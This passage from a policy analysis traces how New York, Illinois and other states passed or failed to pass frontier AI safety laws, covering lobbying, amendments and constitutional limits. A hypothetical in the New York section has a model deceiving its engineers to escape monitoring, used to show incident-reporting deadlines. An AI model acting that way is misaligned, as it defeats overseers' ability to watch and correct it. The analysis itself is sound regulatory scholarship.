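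In the talk, Bores also asked researchers in the AI safety movement to write memos of support, email legislators and question their employers about how they voted in trade associations. He did not credit any advocacy group with the idea for the RAISE Act or its text. Outside groups formally sponsor bills in California, but only legislators do in New York, so there is no similar list of who helped with the bill. Advocates were more visible at the end, in December 2025, when more than 150 parents wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul in support of the bill and The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, urged her not to weaken it.

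Democrats led the effort, with some Republican support. Two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, co-sponsored the bill, and Bores said the Assembly's science and technology committee approved it unanimously. Edward Ra, a Republican who had not yet read the draft, told MIT Technology Review that he had no general problem with requiring safety plans.

### Investors and the press

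There is no direct evidence that New York's investors or technology journalists prompted the RAISE Act. Bores mentions neither in his accounts of how it began. His omission of journalists is only weak evidence against their influence, because such influence on a legislator would seldom leave a record. MIT Technology Review, which wrote about the draft two months before Bores introduced it, is based in Massachusetts.

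The record of investors' positions is mostly one of opposition. On 29 May 2025, about 30 investors sent legislative leaders a letter, which Empire Report published as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). Ten signatories came from one New York firm, Union Square Ventures. Another was Ron Conway, the San Francisco investor who apparently lobbied against SB 1047.

The investors wrote that New York City had more than 2,000 AI startups and that its AI companies had raised over $27 billion since 2019. They warned that strict rules would push these companies to other states. They objected mainly to liability and to the yearly outside audit, and said the audit would give too much power to an unproven auditing industry.

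Bores still described the audit as part of the bill in his talk, less than two weeks before the Senate's session was due to end. The version both chambers passed later in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does not include it. The investors' letter may have contributed to this change, but developers were also sending Bores edits, and the timing alone does not show whose objection mattered.

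Local investors were divided. Bores told Tech Brew that some venture firms and New York startups supported the bill, and he blamed much of the spending against it on California venture capital groups that had declined to comment on his drafts. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by the Californian firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Although its backer was Californian, some of the group's advertisements warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of New York technology jobs.

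### Governor Hochul's rewrite

After the bill passed, industry groups repeated this argument to Hochul. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, said the bill would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for a veto and warned of damage to New York's standing in technology (CCIA, 2025). As in California, the large developers mostly left public opposition to associations. Bores said in his talk that no individual company had opposed the bill publicly, though many were resisting it in private. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), by December Alphabet and Meta were concentrating their New York lobbying money on bills like this one.

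Hochul had an alternative to vetoing the RAISE Act, because a New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will later pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments. Citing two people who had read her proposal, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul had proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of California's SB 53, with minimal changes. The sources said this went beyond what Tech:NYC had requested, since the group preferred some of the original wording to California's.

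City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) described the bargaining that followed. The table compares the three versions.

| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training compute | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
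| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Special rule for smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The rule on smaller models was meant to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models in this way. The change in the size test also exempted companies that train very large models but earn little revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever.

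Legislators got back the 72-hour deadline, which also applies when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. They also got a new office that can write further rules, within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

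It is unclear why Hochul wanted California's text. In the same week that Lapowsky's article appeared, Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. The political fund was backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that it had "scared" Hochul. But Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Copying an existing law also addressed a common industry complaint that companies would face a patchwork of state rules. The Carnegie Endowment praised the final Act for harmonising with California's law.

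In a signing statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul presented the law as a joint project of two technology centres, saying it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". This is weak evidence for the location explanation, because she said it six months after the Legislature had passed the bill, while defending her decision to follow California. "Tech states" is also a much broader category than states where companies develop frontier models.

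The amended Act (New York State Senate, 2026) contains a similar claim. Its first finding is that "New York is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". The June bill had no findings. The amendments took this one from California's text, which contains the same claim about California. They also took the next finding, which lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers. The claim is therefore poor evidence of why New York acted.

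### Whom the Act covers

The amendment's scope clause, published by the New York State Senate, limits the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The clause is one of the few parts of the June bill that survived Hochul's rewrite. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else to use, copy, modify or combine with other software. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises that the location of a company's headquarters does not by itself settle whether the Act covers it. Large developers must register with the state and give the address of their principal place of business and, separately, of any offices in New York, so the drafters evidently expected to regulate companies based elsewhere.

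A hypothetical San Francisco company has no staff in New York. It trained its model in Oregon using 3 × 10^26 operations, had $2 billion in revenue last year and sells subscriptions nationwide. The model exceeds the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the company exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold. Selling a subscription to someone in Buffalo makes the model available in New York, which on a natural reading brings the model within the scope clause.

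By 1 January 2027, this company must register with the new office, known as DIGIT, and pay a share of the office's costs. It must also publish a safety framework, but it can largely reuse the one it wrote for California. Suppose its engineers discover in March that the model has been deceiving them to escape monitoring, outside any test and in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company must report this to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, even though the engineers, the servers and the incident are all on the West Coast. If it misses New York's deadline, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

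The result could be different if the deception involved a newer model that the company had not released and ran only in California and Oregon. Nobody would be developing, deploying or operating that model in New York, so the Act would apparently not cover it. The gap is significant because the Act also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A Manhattan office might close the gap if its staff used the unreleased model, since the model would then be operating partly in New York. OpenAI and other developers have offices in the city, so a branch office may bring an internal model under the Act even though having customers in the state would not. California has stronger authority over models that companies build there and never sell.

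### Limits on laws with effects in other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against such commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this principle the dormant Commerce Clause. The main recent decision on how far it restricts state laws that affect other states is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California imports almost all its pork, so the cost fell mainly on farmers in other states. The farmers argued that California was unlawfully controlling how they ran their businesses.

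The Supreme Court ruled against the farmers. No justice accepted that a state law is almost automatically invalid because its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that companies selling in several states must normally follow the laws of each. The farmers also argued that the burden on interstate commerce outweighed any benefit to Californians. Five justices rejected this, though not all for the same reasons, and the other four would have let the farmers try to prove it.

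The decision puts New York in a fairly strong position. The Act treats a developer in Brooklyn like one in San Francisco, and the scope clause excludes models with no connection to the state. But a challenger could point out that a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, while an AI developer has one team of engineers and usually one way of managing dangerous incidents. New York's rules may therefore affect a developer's conduct everywhere. The argument about excessive burdens would be stronger if several states imposed conflicting duties. Hochul made such a conflict less likely by adopting so much of SB 53.

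A smaller weakness is that the amended Act exempts academic research only at accredited colleges in New York, whereas the June bill exempted accredited colleges anywhere. A university in another state might call this discrimination, though few universities could afford to train a model above the threshold.

*Ross* does not limit Congress, which could still preempt the Act. Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

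### Why market size matters

A developer can avoid New York's rules on its released models by refusing to serve New York, so the state's leverage depends on how much revenue the developer would lose by leaving. If the San Francisco company earned 7 percent of its $2 billion in revenue from New York customers, it would lose $140 million a year. Registering, adapting an existing framework and reporting incidents faster would almost certainly cost much less. The company could instead offer New Yorkers a separate model under separate rules, but this would make little sense because the law mainly requires the company to describe how it manages risk.

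A state with one-fiftieth of New York's customers would put only $2.8 million at stake. That might still be enough to make the company comply with a light disclosure law, especially one that largely repeated California's, but probably not enough to make it redesign a model or delay its release. Market size therefore matters most when a state's demands are expensive to meet. New York gave up its most expensive demand when legislators accepted the removal of the ban on unreasonably risky models.

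Hochul's original proposal would have used even less of this leverage. Large developers already had the same duties in California, so, as Lapowsky observed, repeating them would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too. The 72-hour deadline has a larger effect, because a company that must tell New York about an incident within three days has little reason to keep a slower procedure for California.

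Hochul has since become more ambitious. In September 2026, she said the state was considering emergency shutdown mechanisms for advanced models, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Bores had left this kind of requirement out of his first drafts. In November, she opened a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems independently, and said New York was trying to build a national model for regulation, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported. Democrats had controlled the state throughout, and no major developer had moved its headquarters there, so neither party control nor location explains why she wanted stronger regulation than she had a year earlier.

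The RAISE Act shows that a state can regulate developers based elsewhere, at least when they sell their models in the state. The location of headquarters therefore cannot explain the bill. Neither can the location of investors, because the best-documented local investors were trying to weaken it. Startups and branch offices may still have had an effect, but mainly by giving opponents local jobs to defend. That fits better with the idea that an industry's presence weakens laws than with the idea that it starts them.

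Nearness to the industry mattered indirectly. Bores borrowed much of his bill from SB 1047, which grew out of conversations in San Francisco, and his years in the technology industry helped him adapt it. Market size better explains why New York could expect companies to comply and why Hochul could hope to set a national standard than why the bill existed. Bores argued that states should act because Congress is slow and state legislatures are fast, and he did not mention the number of customers in New York.

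## Illinois: a frontier law in a Democratic state without a major developer

Illinois has a frontier law but no frontier developer. The large American developers are based in California, Washington state and Texas. JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026.

Like New York's law, the Act applies based on where people use a model. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, it covers any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in Illinois, which in practice means every major developer.

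### Competing bills from one party

Illinois Democrats filed a frontier bill, HB 3506, in 2025, but it did not become law. They tried again in February 2026 with several bills. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who represents suburbs north of Chicago, introduced the one that most resembled California's SB 53. Her bill, *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It also planned a public computing resource called ILCompute, obviously modeled on California's CalCompute. Ten senators, all Democrats, co-sponsored the bill.

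Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261*, addressed harm to children as well as catastrophes. It would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan", and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic supported the bill. Anthropic also backed a similar House bill, HB 4705, from Daniel Didech, a Democratic representative from Buffalo Grove. Neither bill became law, nor did HB 4799, another House bill on frontier models.

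OpenAI first backed a very different bill. Senator Bill Cunningham, also a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability if its model contributed to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection covered cases where a model helped someone build a nuclear or biological weapon.

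Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. She said a test of intent or recklessness therefore set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills with legislators in New York and Rhode Island, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

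Democrats therefore sponsored both the bill safety advocates liked least and the ones they preferred. Party may explain why so many legislators took up the subject, but not what they wanted to do about it.

### From negotiation to signature

In April, senators heard nearly four dozen AI bills in two long hearings. OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in private talks. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that SB 315 came out of these talks in mid-May as the main bill in a package of eight. Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of Didech's stricter bill, apparently SB 3261, but switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. SB 315 left out the child protection plan.

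The bill has a low number because Illinois legislators often keep placeholder bills that they can fill with new text late in a session. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation* records that SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical edit to a law on predatory loans. A floor amendment replaced the whole text, and the Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2026. Both chambers had approved it by 29 May, a little over two weeks after the package appeared.

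The Senate voted 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the law firm Akerman. All five opponents were Republicans. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, whereas Edly-Allen's original bill had only Democratic sponsors.

### What Illinois copied and what it added

Most of SB 315 comes from California and New York law. The table shows the closest earlier model for each main provision, based on *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a comparison of the three statutes by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

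| Provision in Illinois | Closest earlier model |
|---|---|
| Thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | California and New York |
| Definition of catastrophic risk | California and New York |
| Published safety framework, and a report before each new model | California and New York |
| Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency | California |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | California |
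| Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models | California |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | New York |
| Ownership statement filed with the state, and fees | New York |
| Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | New York |
| Independent audit every year | Neither law, though earlier versions of both bills had one |
| A federal standard can replace the state's rules only if it also requires audits | Neither law |

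The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins. The Act sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and requires companies to publish the audit results. As in the other two states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so members of the public cannot sue under it.

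An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. If the framework promises two days of tests for help with biological weapons before each release, and the company runs them, the auditor will report that it complied, even if two days is too short to find a serious danger. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the Illinois bill and acknowledged this limit. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) quoted him as saying that a company could do everything it promised "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wanted outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves and whether companies should release them.

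TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected during the debate that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Bramwell (2026) similarly complained in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law relies on a profession that does not yet exist. Legislators gave the profession about a year and a half to form. The two laws on AI assessors and auditors that California enacted in September 2026 may help, since a company could plausibly use the same auditor for both states.

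Illinois's condition on federal standards could matter as much as its audit requirement. All three laws let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. In Illinois, a federal rule that required only disclosure would not qualify, so developers would still need the state audit unless Congress expressly overrode the Act.

### The sponsors' reasons

Didech's case for the bill was not specific to Illinois. Duball and White reported in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that he said he preferred a "federal approach", but that the technology was developing so quickly that states "have had no choice but to step in". At the signing, he argued that the dangers were already real, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. He also referred to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had said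 was too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release to the public.

Edly-Allen's reasons were similar. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," she said at the same event. In May she had compared the state of AI to the "Wild Wild West" and pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Netflix took ten years.

Wiener and Bores had also cited federal inaction. It is common to all fifty states, so it cannot explain why Illinois acted when most others did not. The sponsors' examples of harm are not specific to Illinois either.

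Earlier legislation better shows what set Illinois apart. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case. In August 2024, Pritzker signed HB 3773, which exposes employers to civil rights claims if their use of AI in hiring has a discriminatory effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Signs AI Hiring Bias, Digital Replica Bills Into Law* (2024). A year later, the state banned AI from providing therapy.

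These laws show that Illinois was used to regulating technology companies, including companies based elsewhere. They deal with privacy, discrimination and health care, so they are not evidence that legislators had long worried about catastrophes. Democrats governed the state when it passed each law, which makes this tradition hard to separate from party control.

### The governor's position

Pritzker supported the bill before it reached him. At the signing, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, but many of them were "captive to special interests" that profited from a lack of regulation. Illinois does not lead in AI development or investment, but Pritzker called it "a national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

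He also acted despite the Trump administration's threats to sue states over AI laws and withhold federal money. Edly-Allen dismissed the threats in an Associated Press interview carried in Fox 32 Chicago's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Defying them carried little political risk for a Democratic governor who often criticises the president, and may even have appealed to him.

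After the November 2026 elections, Pritzker called for federal rules on privacy, AI safety and data centres in a 200-point agenda for the incoming Democratic Congress, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. He can cite SB 315 as his record on AI regulation.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of both California bills, says that the company also worked to weaken SB 53 and pressed Governor Hochul to bring New York's bill closer to SB 53. Calvin opposes OpenAI and has a grievance against it, since the company subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. But Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* also reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input into the California and New York laws, and that both largely reflected the company's preferences. A spokesperson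 for Newsom denied that any one party had engineered his decisions.

OpenAI's position in Illinois changed in about a month. In mid-April, the company was still defending the liability shield. Later that month, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead in "advancing aligned frameworks". On 13 May, the company endorsed SB 315, including the audit. On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states.

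Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, uses the term "reverse federalism" for a strategy in which several large states pass laws that mirror one another, developers apply the common rules everywhere, and Congress eventually has a ready-made standard to adopt. The usual argument for leaving matters to the states is instead that they can try different policies and learn from the results. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, still wanted states to be "laboratories of democracy" on subjects such as youth protection and electricity. On frontier safety, he warned them against "policy creep" and against doing highly technical reviews of models, which he thought federal experts should do.

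Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the industry's lobbying on data privacy. When Congress failed to pass a privacy law, lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, but Lehane said OpenAI was now asking for relatively strong rules, partly to reduce public opposition to AI.

The audit requirement makes OpenAI's support harder to dismiss as public relations. Calvin said he would have expected the company to ask Illinois for the same law as California and New York, without audits, and described its conduct as "a deliberate reset" after some of its earlier tactics had failed. Even so, OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because it had already avoided the new liability in SB 3261 and the auditors will check its compliance with a framework it writes itself. Engine, which lobbies for startups, suspects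 that the shared template suits the largest developers and will raise costs for smaller companies that build on their models.

### How the text moved between states

The three laws are so similar that the GW Regulatory Studies Center said they form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". Several people and organisations worked on more than one of them. Wisor's group sponsored SB 53 before he helped with the Illinois bill. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047, before he joined Encode. OpenAI's lobbyists worked in all three states and openly wanted the texts to match.

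A legislator can copy another state's published law without anyone's help. Edly-Allen's SB 3312 already included California's framework, incident reports and computing plan on 3 February, more than three months before OpenAI endorsed SB 315. OpenAI's endorsement therefore did not bring the Californian model to Illinois, although it may have helped keep the final text close to that model. The official summary of SB 3312 mentions no audit, so the audit requirement in SB 315 was probably added later, from another bill or from the negotiations.

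Much less is known about who funds the advocacy groups active in Illinois than about who funded the supporters of SB 1047. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarises a Politico investigation from September 2026, reported that groups in favour of tougher rules could now afford a lasting presence in state capitals, and that some had received support "connected to Anthropic". The summary names no groups and gives no sums, and "connected" might refer to money from the company, its employees or someone else close to it. The report is therefore not good evidence that Anthropic funded the work of Encode or the Secure AI Project in Illinois.

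Anthropic's own role in Illinois is much better documented. The company supported SB 3261, HB 4705 and SB 315. Its lobbyist James Hartmann told a Senate committee that it backed SB 315, and its representatives attended the signing. Critics in the industry accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its competitors. The company replies that its proposals apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and would not burden startups. The accusation is weaker in Illinois because OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, also backed SB 315.

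### What Illinois means for the party explanation

Illinois fits the party explanation well in most respects. The known sponsors of the competing bills were Democrats, Democratic senators put together the package, and the Democratic speaker of the House, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, set up a working group of House Democrats to agree on a policy. A Democratic governor then signed the result. Critics also saw the state in partisan terms. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, had grouped Illinois with California, Colorado and New York as states trying to impose their concerns about AI on the country.

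Partisanship alone does not explain the votes, however. Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats in the Senate and 78 of the 118 in the House, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted for SB 315 despite the Trump administration's threats. A minority party risks little by supporting a bill that is certain to pass, and the support of the largest developers made voting yes easier. But if Republican legislators disliked frontier regulation on principle, more than five of them would probably have voted no.

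Party control seems to have mattered more before the final vote, when Democrats decided which bills got hearings and floor time. This supports the version of the party explanation in which many state Republicans would accept such laws but seldom get to vote on one, because either their leaders do not bring it forward or the White House objects.

The approach also has some support on the right. In an October 2026 comparison of the three laws, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Conservatives can more easily accept a law that mainly requires companies to disclose and keep their own promises than one that tells them what to build.

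### What remains of the location explanation

SB 315 rules out any version of the location explanation that requires a state to have a frontier developer's headquarters before it passes a frontier law. Counting hired lobbyists as a local presence would make the explanation fit Illinois, but almost any state would then qualify once it proposed a serious bill.

A weaker version of the industry explanation is more plausible. Companies and advocates based in California or Washington, DC, may influence where bills pass by choosing the states in which they push for laws. OpenAI did choose Illinois, and its support made passage easier. But Lehane's reasons for the choice support the party explanation. He told Politico that regulation was coming to California, New York and Illinois anyway "because they're deep blue states that tend to be more regulatory-oriented", and that the only question was what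 kind. He had an interest in presenting the laws as inevitable, because that makes his company's endorsement look realistic. Still, Illinois Democrats had filed HB 3506 the year before, so OpenAI's campaign did not introduce the subject there.

The other attraction of matching California and New York was the three states' combined size. Legislators estimated that together they have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market, though Dougherty, who reported the estimate, did not explain how they reached the second figure. Illinois alone has less than 4 percent of the population. If a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue earned 4 percent of it in Illinois, leaving the state would cost $80 million a year, almost certainly more than an audit. Illinois could therefore make a moderately expensive demand on its own, and matching the other two states kept developers'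 remaining compliance costs low.

Illinois's lack of AI developer headquarters may also help explain why its law is stricter. Andreessen Horowitz complained in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state proposals would impose significant costs on out-of-state developers, "often with unclear in-state benefits". Legislators in a state without developers have less reason to worry about those costs. Lehane told Politico that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would reduce their states' share of the AI economy.

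Pritzker signed an audit requirement that California and New York had dropped, but he did not face the same pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill by the time it reached him. If either company had fought the audit and threatened to take jobs or investment elsewhere, his decision would have been a much better test of whether a state with little to lose regulates more strictly.

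## Washington, Colorado, Connecticut and Massachusetts: Democratic states with other outcomes

Democratic control of state government was not enough to produce a frontier law. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in Washington, Colorado, Connecticut and Massachusetts throughout 2024, 2025 and 2026. Unlike Illinois, however, none of the four had a full frontier law on 1 December 2026.

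| State | Frontier bill | How far it went | Main AI laws passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | None known | — | Rules on chatbots and on labelling AI content, 2026 |
| Colorado | None known with full duties; a 2025 bill to protect whistleblowers | Did not become law | High-risk AI law of 2024, replaced in May 2026 |
| Connecticut | One part of SB 5 | Signed in May 2026 | SB 5, mostly on chatbots and hiring |
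| Massachusetts | S. 2630, then part of an economic development bill | Passed the Senate; in negotiation with the House | None of general scope |

### Washington: two large employers and no known frontier bill

Washington is the closest test of the two explanations. It has a Democratic government and the headquarters of Microsoft and Amazon, so a frontier bill should have appeared there early under either one.

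There is no sign that Washington legislators introduced a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2025 or 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name six states with new bills of this kind in 2026, and Washington is not among them, though they do not claim that the list is complete. IAPP's tracker also lists none in Washington. It was current to 3 March 2026, nine days before the session ended, and could also have listed bills from 2025, since Washington carries unfinished bills over from odd years to even ones. The tracker could have missed a minor bill, but probably not one that legislators took seriously.

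The Legislature was still active on AI. In 2024 it created a task force under Attorney General Bob Ferguson, who had asked for it and became governor the next year. The task force's final report was not due until July 2026. In March 2026 Ferguson signed HB 2225, a law on companion chatbots, and HB 1170, which requires large providers of generative AI to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce. These laws address deception and harm to individual users, especially children.

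Microsoft and Amazon had no frontier bill in Washington State to support or oppose, so their views can only be inferred from other evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that a government agency license the most capable models, which goes well beyond anything in California's SB 53. Both companies joined the voluntary commitments that developers made to the White House that year. Amazon also belongs to NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbied against frontier bills in California and New York. This evidence does not show what either company would do about a frontier bill in Washington State.

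Microsoft and Amazon could still be the reason Washington has no frontier AI bill. A legislator who expects the state's two best-known employers to fight a bill may never file it, and that decision leaves no record. But Washington has not usually spared these companies. Its 2023 law on health data lets individuals sue, and Amazon was the defendant in the first case under it. Legislators also rejected several versions of a general privacy bill that Microsoft supported, partly because many of them wanted people to be able to sue under that law too. Microsoft's presence in the state did lead to a law on terms the company favored in 2020, when a senator who worked for Microsoft sponsored a bill on facial recognition.

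Different priorities explain Washington's record at least as well. The state's legislative sessions last only 60 days in even-numbered years, the task force gave legislators a reason to wait, and no legislator there seems to have taken up catastrophic risk as Wiener and Bores did. Microsoft and Amazon also have less at stake in a frontier law than their size suggests. CSIS counted no model from either company above the usual compute threshold. Microsoft's role in frontier AI is largely to invest in OpenAI and supply it with computing power, and Amazon does the same for Anthropic.

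Washington is therefore weak evidence that host states protect their employers, since nobody had to block anything. It is stronger evidence against the location explanation, at least when location is measured by headquarters. A defender could reply that San Francisco's researchers and activists matter more than head offices. Wiener's account supports that reply, but the location explanation would then apply to only one city.

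### Colorado: a law aimed at another problem

Colorado passed the country's first broad AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53. It covered high-risk AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or government services. It required both the developers of these systems and the organisations using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

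Suppose a bank in Denver buys software that scores loan applications. Colorado's 2024 law would have required the software company to tell the bank how it had trained and tested the product and about its known risks. The bank would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's effects every year, tell applicants that it was using AI, and give anyone it turned down an explanation and a chance to appeal. The law's main duties would not have applied to a chatbot that helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, because nobody would have been using the chatbot to decide anything about a person.

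The law had trouble from the start, much of it from Democrats. Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They could not agree on how, so in a special session in August 2025 they postponed it from February to June 2026. President Trump then singled it out for criticism in his order against state AI laws. Early in 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan still called its future uncertain. The law that replaced it in May still concerns automated decisions about people, but it relies more on notices and explanations than on a duty to prevent discrimination.

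Colorado Democrats took one step towards frontier regulation. A 2025 bill, HB 25-1212, would have protected workers at developers of large models who reported risks to public safety, but it did not become law.

Democratic control therefore gave Colorado ambitious AI regulation, but its focus was civil rights, and legislators elsewhere looked to it for that reason. Massachusetts legislators filed H 97, a bill with much the same duties, which Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as failed. Even Texas borrowed from Colorado's approach. The long argument over SB 24-205 may also have made Colorado legislators reluctant to fight AI companies again, although nothing on record shows that it kept a frontier bill from being written.

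### Connecticut: a partial frontier law

Connecticut first considered a bill much like Colorado's. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, nearly got it through in 2024, but the Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto. Duball and White reported that SB 5 was the compromise after three years of debate. The legislature passed it on 1 May 2026 and Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*. Some accounts give 29 May, when his office announced the signing, as Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut's Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026) explains.

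The Connecticut law has 39 sections, and most have nothing to do with frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists rules on companion chatbots, hiring software, social media, the labelling of AI content and notices of AI-related layoffs. The hiring rules are narrower than Colorado's first law. The law firm Freshfields sees a division of duties between developers and users similar to Colorado's, but only for employment, and Holland & Knight (2026) observed that the Connecticut text does not address "algorithmic discrimination".

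Connecticut's frontier provisions took effect on 1 October 2026. They apply to anyone who trains, or intends to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. These developers may not punish a whistleblower, or an employee responsible for catastrophic risks who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The ban also covers contracts and internal policies that would allow such punishment (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Large developers must also give staff a way to report risks anonymously and keep company leaders informed about what happens to the reports.

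These duties closely match the employee provisions of California's SB 53, but Connecticut's law omits the rest of SB 53. A developer can comply with Connecticut's law without writing a safety framework, publishing anything about a new model or telling the state about a dangerous incident.

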